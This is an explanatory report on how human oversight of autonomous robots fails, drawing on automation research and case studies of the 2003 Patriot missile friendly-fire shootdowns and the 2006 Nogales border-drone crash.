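# How human oversight of autonomous robots and robot fleets fails

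## How people supervise robots and why it is hard

Human oversight of robots means making a person responsible for a machine that moves and acts mostly by itself. That person is the operator, whose job is to watch, help or stop one or more robots, either on the spot or remotely, sometimes from another country. Operators include the test driver in a prototype self-driving car, the pilot of an unmanned aircraft, the crew of an automated missile battery and the call-centre worker who advises a stuck robotaxi. In the usual arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, the person sets goals, monitors and intervenes, while the machine handles the moment-to-moment control. The robot's delegated autonomy is whatever it is allowed to decide and do without a person's prior approval.

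Companies and regulators rely on operators to keep robots from going out of control. Between 2003 and 2026, problems with this safeguard arose with missile batteries in Iraq, a border-patrol drone in Arizona, a test car in Tempe, drone light shows in Melbourne and Orlando, and robotaxis in San Francisco, Austin and Wuhan. The record overrepresents failures because investigators write reports about crashes and rarely about operators who noticed a fault early and pressed stop.

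### Where the person can stand

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines a system's level of automation by how the parts of a task are divided between the person and the machine, and says this division can change while the system runs. With robots, it helps to ask what happens if the operator does nothing.

Under direct control, a person drives or flies the robot. The industry calls it remote driving when someone in an office steers, accelerates and brakes a distant car. The operator has to notice what any driver would notice, and decide and act without a break. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on automated factories, that people working by hand often get enough feedback within a few seconds to correct their own errors. The weak point is the data link, because video takes time to reach the operator and commands take time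 to get back to the car. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a survey of seven American self-driving companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about four metres in that time. Tesla told the senator's staff that its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. A car at that speed travels about 1.3 metres during the same delay.

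When an operator must approve each action, the machine proposes one and waits. The crew of a missile battery, for example, might have to authorise every launch. They must notice the proposal, judge whether the evidence supports it and press a button. If they do nothing, the machine does not act, which is fine for a robot arm but could be fatal for a battery with a missile coming at it. How long approval takes depends on how much the operator checks, and Bainbridge doubted that anyone could check much. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable.

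A veto reverses the default, so the machine goes ahead unless someone objects. The operator may have only seconds to spot a wrong action before it happens, decide against the machine and object. Air-defence batteries in automatic mode work this way. The safety driver in a test car also holds a veto, but it is harder to use because the car gives no notice of what it is about to do, and the driver must recognise a bad manoeuvre from the road itself. People with a veto don't choose when they have to step in, and Bainbridge cites work showing that people need time to shift from monitoring to controlling even when they do choose the moment.

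Most robotaxi companies use a different arrangement, in which the operator responds when the car sends a request. *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Phil Koopman, uses an industry consortium's definition of remote assistance, in which a distant person gives advice while the vehicle's software keeps driving. Koopman, a critic of the practice, has worked on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years. The software, rather than the operator, has to detect that it needs help, and if it doesn't, no operator is alerted. Once a request arrives, the operator has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene without having seen what led up to it, then send an answer.

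Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that its assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle. The company puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. If the delay is similar in both directions, a question to an overseas centre and its answer spend about half a second in transit. The assistant probably takes longer than that to read the scene. Other companies gave Senator Markey's office average delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. According to the senator's staff, no research or federal standard has identified the delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

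The companies and Koopman disagree about whether such advice amounts to control. All seven companies told Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous guidance, and Waymo says its system can reject any suggestion. Koopman replies that answering the software's questions often means making a safety decision, such as whether a shape in the road is a person, whether a car may cross into the oncoming lane, or whether it can move after a crash. He cites a January 2024 incident in which a Waymo car went through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, with no reported injuries. Koopman's argument is stronger, because software can overrule advice that conflicts with clear sensor readings, but it sends a request when the readings are unclear, which is when it has the least basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

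The last position is watching over many robots at once. The operator must notice which robots need attention, decide which comes first, and do whatever that one requires while the others wait. Fan-out is the researchers' term for the number of robots one person can supervise before performance suffers. Companies want it high because putting a driver in every car removes much of the saving. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants answer requests rather than watch screens, and requests normally come at scattered times, which makes this ratio less alarming. How often requests come is unknown because every company refused to tell Markey's office. Waits can become long when a common-cause failure, meaning one event that disables or confuses many robots together, sets off all the requests at once. If 43 cars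 call the same assistant at the same time and each call takes a minute, the last car waits 42 minutes.

### Running away, and stopping in the wrong place

Runaway behaviour is motion or action that the operators did not intend and cannot stop in time. If a car accelerates for no reason but stops when the driver brakes, it has malfunctioned but has not run away. Even a slow robot can run away if its operator is too busy elsewhere to stop it in time.

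Robots can be designed to stop when something is wrong. For automated vehicles, designers specify a minimal risk condition, the state, usually a stop, that the vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that a car that cannot reach its remote assistants in time will typically pull off to the side of the road. Markey's staff object that this assumes the car can get off the road without the assistants' help.

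Stopping a robot can itself be dangerous. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that industrial machinery should shut itself down where that is simple and inexpensive, but that some processes "must be stabilized rather than shut-down", such as an aircraft in flight. The same distinction applies to robots. A warehouse cart can halt anywhere, but a drone over a crowd cannot, and it needs a plan for a lost link, meaning the loss of its radio or data connection to the operator. A car can stop safely on most streets, but stopping on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance is very dangerous. An operator therefore has to guard against both a robot that keeps moving when it should stop and one that stops where it is unsafe, and a command that prevents the first may cause the second.

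### Seeing, understanding, anticipating

To tell which failure is under way, the operator needs situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means now, and projecting what will happen next. Suppose a delivery robot has stopped on a railway crossing. At the first level, its operator sees a stationary robot and a pair of rails on the video feed. At the second, the operator realises that the software has classed the lowered barrier as a wall, so the robot will not move by itself. At the third, the operator realises that a train will arrive before the barrier lifts. An operator who reaches only the first level may assume the robot is safe, because a stationary robot usually is.

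Some kinds of robot are harder to monitor than others. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor a simulated car and a simulated drone. After about ten quiet seconds, up to three other vehicles approached at 15 metres per second from about 50 metres away, a distance they would cover in a little over three seconds. Threats to the car could come from eight positions on flat ground, and threats to the drone from 14 positions at three heights. Participants reported lower awareness and a heavier workload with the drone, mainly because the scene was more demanding and they understood it less well. A vest that vibrated on the side facing the threat raised their awareness without adding to their workload.

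These were self-ratings, which Wang and colleagues note track people's confidence more closely than their accuracy. The participants also only had to watch and report, without having to stop anything, and each knew that something was about to happen.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Real operators spend most of their time waiting for something that doesn't happen, and Bainbridge worked out how this affects them. She wrote mainly about chemical and power plants, with some examples from cockpits. Her argument relies on other people's studies, with no experiment of her own, and traces the consequences of the designer's intentions.

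The designer sees the operator as unreliable and tries to replace the operator with automation. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate, which form "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In nearly every plant, the operator must still monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over manual control takes practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new output level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a novice. Taking over is even harder because it happens when something is wrong with the plant and it needs unusual handling.

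Taking over from an automated system also requires knowledge, and Bainbridge distinguished two kinds. The first is a long-term understanding of how the process behaves, which people develop by operating it and seeing the results. They don't retain classroom teaching without practice. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. The second is a current picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but someone who has to step in quickly must act without it.

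Bainbridge was most pessimistic about monitoring, which looks like the easier duty. Wartime and post-war research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Staging extra failures to keep operators alert teaches them to distrust the system. The automation may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. The underlying difficulty is that the company installed the machine because it outperforms the operator, but still tells the operator to check its work.

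Bored operators may turn automation off. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or train on simulators. Drilled responses can give operators more time in moderately fast failures. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted reliable automatic protection, whatever it cost. If nobody could provide it and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not exist. She also saw that the best automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

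Her argument also applies to robots, but the timing is worse. A plant may give its operator several minutes to work out what is happening. A car in traffic may give one or two seconds, and a remote assistant who picks up a request has not had a quarter of an hour beforehand to get a feel for the street. Bainbridge also reported that automation helps in some situations. In one pair of experiments, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots planned further ahead during emergencies when the autopilot was flying. Automating routine work can free operators to think, provided they are already engaged with the problem.

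### Out of the loop

Endsley and Esin Kiris later tested part of this in the laboratory. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), they automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to recommend or make decisions. They varied how much control people kept, then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide once they were on their own. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the change from working out the problem to passively receiving a solution, though they inferred this from the pattern of results. The task was much calmer than dealing with a robot heading for a pedestrian, but the slower decisions still matter because robot operators have very little time to decide.

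A second experiment, Endsley and Kaber's (1999) *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, split a control task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, and gave thirty people different shares of the work. Letting the machine carry out the chosen action helped most during normal operation but hurt recovery when the machine failed. When the machine did the choosing, people reported less workload and had higher awareness. So it matters which part of the job people give up, and keeping them busy with every part doesn't solve the problem.

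Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such results transfer to real control rooms. Drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, they wrote that human factors models "have shown little utility in predicting performance outcomes". Their objection is a good reason not to use a laboratory task to calculate how many seconds a given robotaxi assistant will need. It does not refute the narrower point that an operator who was not following events has to catch up before acting well.

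People who supervise machines can make three related errors. Automation complacency is checking a machine too little because it has usually been right. Automation bias is accepting a machine's recommendation over other evidence, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Mode confusion is believing that the machine or its controls are in one state when they are in another, and it can happen even to people who are paying full attention. A possible example is the crash of an Airbus A320 on approach to Strasbourg in 1992. Training slides by SA Technologies suggest that the crew meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

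### Four questions for every case

Four questions help establish whether an operator could have prevented an accident, which is hard to tell from the operator's title. If the answer to any of them is no, the robot was without effective human control at that moment.

To prevent an accident, a supervisor has to see the problem, understand it and act in time. For the delivery robot on the crossing, seeing the problem depends on whether a camera showed the rails and whether anyone had the job of looking. The supervisor then has to tell whether the robot is waiting safely or about to be hit, and has to notice the problem, catch up on the situation, decide what to do and send a command before the train arrives.

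An operator who spots a problem can make the robot act only if the communication link works, the robot's software accepts the command, and the operator has the authority to give it. In February 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped car. Any other remote assistant who recognized that a car had stopped in a dangerous place would have had to get someone on that team to move it.

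## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air-defence crews shot down two coalition aircraft. On 22 March they hit a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot batteries also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none of those missiles did any damage.

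A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control van in which two soldiers watch the screens. A computer tracks and classifies whatever the radar picks up. Soldiers must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode but can only veto launches in automatic mode (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and had warned against relying on the automatic mode long before the war.

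Patriot's engineers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where friendly aircraft fly. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the computer handled ambiguous tracks badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles because there was too little time for a person to manage each step, and the Army came out of the war confident in the mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 urging caution, but it had no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior warrant officer from the investigating team told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened.

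### One minute over Kuwait

The British board of inquiry had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, which was still 22 March in London, the aircraft was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet.

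A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. The computer matched the plane's descent to its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile, coming straight at them.

The system also challenged the track by radio, a procedure called identification friend or foe (IFF). A transponder in each friendly aircraft is meant to answer automatically in code, but the Tornado's did not. The board concluded that it had a fault, most likely a power failure, with no indication in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the transponder before engine start, and the navigator had checked its switches in flight. The battery could send the encrypted challenge, Mode 4, but lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the missing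 codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power would presumably not have answered either challenge.

The crew could check little else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. They also had no data link to give them a wider picture of the airspace. The board thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

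According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its soldiers, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The board's figure is probably more reliable, because the board reconstructed the event in detail and Hawley mentions his figure only in passing.

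Whether the crew could have saved the Tornado by doing nothing depends on the battery's mode, which the British summary does not specify. The summary says that the crew launched the missile, but Hawley's account implies that the battery was in automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board described the operating protocol in Iraq as largely automatic. An automatic battery would have fired unless the crew stopped it, but in semi-automatic mode waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the British board believed that the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

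US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, as the Pentagon reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### An order to get ready

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before a battery fired. Some units left the computer in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. This added an improvised approval step to a system that was still set to fire by default.

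On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker, used for the final approach, picked up White's jet. The safeguard had made this mode confusion possible, because the same command now meant both "prepare" and "fire".

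Accounts of who was at fault differ. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The military concluded in a published summary that two batteries had misidentified the aircraft and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The summary did not specify which procedures, so outsiders cannot use it to check Hawley's defence of the crews. White's father, a former combat pilot, told reporters he did not hold the soldiers responsible, according to a December 2004 article by Thomas Ricks in the AI Incident Database.

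### Faulty machines and trusting crews

Several of the errors were technical. The computer misclassified a descending aircraft, the Tornado's transponder failed without a warning, and the radar generated a false track. Hawley reported that operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers had not fully fixed the problem and information about it had not reached the training courses. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

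According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them about generic threats but not how to spot false alarms. The Army's own board complained of "rote drills", and Hawley found that units tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Planners had drawn up the Tornado's route home without taking account of where the Patriot batteries were.

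Some of the technical faults came from human decisions. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The British board thought they should have been tailored to the known Iraqi threat. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot shootdowns and other military accidents to software design choices made long before, with little input from the soldiers who would use the software. Hawley likewise blamed "undisciplined automation", his term for leaving operators whatever the designers could not automate, a practice Bainbridge had criticised in factories.

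The rarity of real threats helps to explain why the crews' trust was dangerous even though it seemed reasonable. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the war, and Patriot crews shot down two of those aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. Almost any operator would call that reliable. But the batteries faced only nine real missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. When real threats are so rare, false alarms make up a large share of all alarms even if their rate is very low. The record was worse for anti-radiation missiles, since the only target that US crews engaged as one was the Tornado.

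### Why a veto is weaker than approval

Operators may fail to act because they miss a symbol, misread it, wait for headquarters to answer or run out of time. Any of these lapses lets the missile launch if the operator has only a veto, but prevents the launch if the system needs the operator's approval to fire.

A soldier who must approve a launch can wait when in doubt, but vetoing one requires some reason to think the computer is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no such reason. Because of the transponder fault, they did not receive the signal that would have identified the aircraft as friendly, and without a data link they had few other ways to find out. Hawley adds that the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

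Requiring human approval does not guarantee effective oversight, because a crew that has learned to trust the computer may approve whatever it recommends. If the battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode after all, its crew did this. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. The Pentagon requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but he says this has sometimes meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

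The argument against requiring approval before firing is that missile defence may leave no time for it. Hawley accepts this for a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together and could overwhelm a crew that insisted on judging each one. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile would often arrive before the Air Force gave permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

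This argument justifies automatic fire under a heavy missile attack, but it does little to justify it against the Tornado. The Tornado was a single track, the crew had about a minute, and a short delay would probably have cleared it. Letting the system fire by default only at ballistic missiles, and requiring approval for everything else, might have saved the Tornado. It would not have saved White, because the computer had classified the false track as a ballistic missile, and any rule based on target type is subject to the computer's classification errors.

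### Experiments on accepting a computer's identification

The crews' readiness to accept the computer's classification is an example of automation bias, which researchers have since studied with a similar task. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds, each with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

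In most rounds, participants answered, received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had finished extensive testing or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. They did so more often when the adviser had finished its testing, and less often if they had done well during practice. The main finding was that, with an AI adviser, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people trust AI before they have learned its limits.

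Switching is an imperfect measure of bias, because taking advice can be sensible. During practice, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five on a two-choice question, barely better than guessing. Someone who knows they are guessing has good reason to defer to an extensively tested adviser.

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separated good advice from bad. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

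| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of AI rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of AI rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. They also paid more attention to whether the adviser had finished its testing. The study cannot show that their training was responsible, because the cadets were volunteers and took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce the bias, but that the cadets' preparation was "probably not representative of the average military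 right now".

The last row of the table is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine, although Kahn and colleagues interpret it that way. The comparison seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, who had no reason to switch. Each of the 702 people played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so there should be about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice in total. The comparison uses 1,592.

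Both experiments also gave participants better conditions for independent judgement than a Patriot crew has. Participants made their own identification before they saw the computer's, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol from the start. Participants who did nothing kept their own answer, but when a crew does nothing in automatic mode, the computer's answer stands. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure failures to act, which matter most when operators have only a veto. They also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. That finding would apply to a Patriot crew that had seen few false alarms.

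### What changed afterwards

The Army later replaced the standby workaround with a control called Weapon Safe (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, operators must explicitly consent to an engagement, and readying the launchers no longer amounts to an order to fire. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot launches in 2017. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

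Training changed less. Instructors added scenarios based on the 2003 incidents and taught crews how to query the computer's classifications, and the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. After the war, the Army tested new Patriot software with a larger command post meant to give crews a fuller picture. But Hawley reported that friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" in the tests. His team then showed the Army a course built around difficult cases and expert coaching. Units gained access to the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. In 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were still too short for such a complex system, and that soldiers moved on to other posts before they became truly proficient.

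## The border drone crash at Nogales, 2006, and aircraft that stopped answering

At about 3.50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) surveillance drone, a Predator B with a 66-foot wingspan, hit a hillside near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and found nothing wrong with the engine (*Brief of Accident*, 2007). The pilot had shut it down without realising, and had then agreed to cut the radio link in the hope that the drone would fly itself to safety.

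The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and very little information, whereas the drone's pilot had an aircraft flying on autopilot, a checklist for the fault and a spare control station nearby.

### One lever with two jobs

The crew flew the drone from a ground control station at an Army airfield in Sierra Vista, Arizona. The station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent worked the drone's camera from the second. If the pilot's console failed, he could transfer control of the aircraft to the camera console, where some of the levers, including the condition lever, then took on new functions.

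| Lever position | When the console flies the aircraft | When the console works the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve opens, so the engine can run | Iris opens wider |
| Middle | Fuel valve closes and the engine stops | Iris locks |
| Back | Propeller blades turn edge-on to the wind | Iris narrows |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle position, which would cut off the fuel as soon as the camera console took over the aircraft. The only protection was the checklist, which required the pilot to match the levers on the new console to those on the old one before switching. It also required a pilot in each seat, but CBP's procedure called for a technician to act as the second pilot.

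Pilots could realistically expect to have to switch consoles, because the consoles kept freezing. A log in the control station listed 16 lock-ups since December 2005, with no data to explain them. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the head of CBP, the agency and its contractor had come to accept the lock-ups as routine and cleared them by turning the power off and on. The contractor was General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, which built the drone and supplied its pilots. On the afternoon before the crash, a technician could not connect the pilot's console to the aircraft. On the manufacturer's advice, he swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles. This seemed to work, and the drone took off almost two hours late. The NTSB objected that such a swap may move the fault to the backup console.

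### Two minutes at the second console

The pilot began his second shift of the night at 3 a.m. Soon afterwards one of his screens went blank, then came back with its data frozen. The autopilot was holding altitude, speed and heading, so the drone would presumably have kept flying level while he worked through the checklist. He told investigators that he was in a "hurry". He asked the Border Patrol agent to give up the other seat, and the agent left the station. At some point he also phoned his former instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp. Then he transferred control without using the checklist or moving the lever.

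The station's recorders logged the transfer at 3:32:57. An engine-out warning appeared on the console's lower display four seconds later, and the camera picture disappeared 14 seconds after that. All data from the drone stopped at 3:35:03, presumably because the technician had switched off the transmitter.

During those two minutes the pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The technician recalled him saying that the second console had locked up as well, but the NTSB established from the recorded data that it was working. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

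Neither console seemed to work, so the two men decided to trigger the drone's lost-link routine, a stored flight plan that it follows when it stops receiving commands. Each later said the decision was his own. The technician switched off the ground data terminal, which sent the pilot's commands to the aircraft. They expected the drone to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until someone could reconnect.

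The drone started the routine but could not climb without an engine. It glided down until it was too low for the station's radio, which needs a clear line of sight. To save its battery, the drone had already shut off its satellite link and the transponder that reported its identity and altitude to air traffic control. The instructor arrived just after the technician had switched off the terminal, looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong positions. He tried to reconnect from that station and from a mobile one that had been running all night, but the drone was already too low. It glided for about a quarter of an hour, passing below the band of airspace reserved for it. The pilot told air traffic controllers that he had lost the link, but not that the aircraft was descending.

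### The pilot, the lever and the alarm

The NTSB gave two probable causes: the pilot's failure to use the checklist, and the absence of a flight instructor, whom CBP had required to be present when he flew. It found that the unresolved lock-ups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and CBP's weak oversight of the programme also contributed.

The pilot had 27 hours on the Predator B and 519 on the older Predator A, whose console has no equivalent of the Predator B's condition lever. His training form listed five exercises he had not completed, including airborne handovers, and nothing in his records covered switching between consoles. An Air Force officer had to approve pilots for CBP, which did not yet have a fully trained official of its own for the job. Without waiting for that approval, General Atomics asked CBP's trainee official, who agreed verbally that the pilot could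 fly if an instructor was in the room. Ten days after the crash, the Air Force officer rejected the pilot because his training was incomplete.

The alarms were little help to him. The station used a single tone for every fault, and the technician who heard it assumed it meant the satellite link had dropped. On the pilot's console, engine readings on the main display turn red when they fall too low. The camera console's main display did not normally show engine readings, since a camera operator has no use for them. The engine warning appeared on a lower display, among several other highlighted messages that the software had not ranked by urgency.

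In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues argue that the NTSB's report left out many latent errors, meaning weaknesses that existed before anyone in the control station made a mistake. This is a fair criticism of the probable cause, which starts with the pilot, but less fair to the board's letter, where it criticises the lever, the alarms, the maintenance and the training, and makes 17 recommendations to CBP.

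The best evidence that the design was at fault is an earlier incident described in that letter. In July 2004, a US Coast Guard crew was flying an Altair, a very similar drone from the same manufacturer. The crew switched operating positions, which cut off the fuel and stopped the engine. Two crews had now shut down an engine this way, so it is hard to blame one careless pilot. The Coast Guard crew restarted its engine, which suggests that CBP could have saved its aircraft too. The instructor's reaction also suggests this, because he saw what was wrong as soon as he looked at the levers. If he had been in the room, as CBP required, he would probably have saved the drone.

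After the crash, engineers proposed a change that would block a transfer whenever the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. This is better than a checklist because it still works when the pilot is rushing. The NTSB could not tell whether the change had solved the problem, because CBP and General Atomics had not released the design details. The lock-ups also continued. In November 2006, a console froze during the flight of another CBP Predator B. The pilot sent the drone back to its airfield, but a camera fault changed his view during the landing and he steered it off the runway.

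### Mode confusion

A control that does different things at different times makes mode confusion more likely. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this problem in airline cockpits. For *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), they had airline pilots fly a simulated flight using a flight management system, the computer that flies an airliner along a programmed route. The flight included events that tested how well the pilots understood the system and whether they could keep track of what it was doing. The pilots could operate it in standard situations, but the gaps in their knowledge mattered in abnormal situations where time was short.

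The following year, Sarter and Woods argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that automation had made mode errors harder to avoid. A simple device changes mode only when someone changes it, so the user only has to remember the last mode they chose. A modern autopilot can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude. Pilots therefore have to keep checking its mode even when they have touched nothing, and they need displays that make a change obvious.

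The Nogales pilot changed the mode himself, so his case is closer to the older kind of error, but he did not see everything that changed with it. One command moved control of the aircraft to a new console and switched a lever from controlling the camera to controlling the fuel valve. It is unclear whether he had forgotten the lever's second function or knew about it and rushed. Only forgetting would strictly count as mode confusion.

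His second mistake fits the definition better, and it did more damage. He believed the camera console had frozen, but it was working normally and sending the aircraft its lever settings. If he had known this, he would have had a reason to look at the levers. Instead, he and the technician cut the only connection he could still have used to restart the engine.

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot and co-author of the analysis by Carrigan and colleagues, thinks companies that run driverless vehicles are repeating the military's mistakes (Axios' *Future of Mobility*, 2026). In one military case, remote operators shut down a drone's engine when they meant to launch a missile. Some companies now control autonomous shuttle buses with off-the-shelf video game controllers, which Cummings says can lead to mode confusion. She says such confusion was a factor in a recent shuttle crash in Orlando.

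### Orders written before take-off

Since a drone cannot halt in mid-air, its operators decide in advance what it will do if it loses its link. According to the NTSB, a Predator B that lost its link turned to a preset heading, went to full power and climbed for 51 seconds, skipping the climb if it was already high enough. It then flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles away at a preset altitude. Once it arrived, or after 30 minutes, it followed a stored series of positions and altitudes until someone restored the link. It could not land by itself, so if nobody reconnected, it would run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route.

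In this unusual form of delegated autonomy, people make all the decisions hours or weeks in advance, including where the aircraft may crash, and the aircraft carries them out when nobody can override them. The routine often works. Air traffic controllers expected the Nogales drone to follow the same course as on several earlier occasions, when it had lost its link and returned to base. But whoever writes the routine has to guess what condition the aircraft will be in. CBP's routine assumed the engine would be running and had no way to restart it if it stopped.

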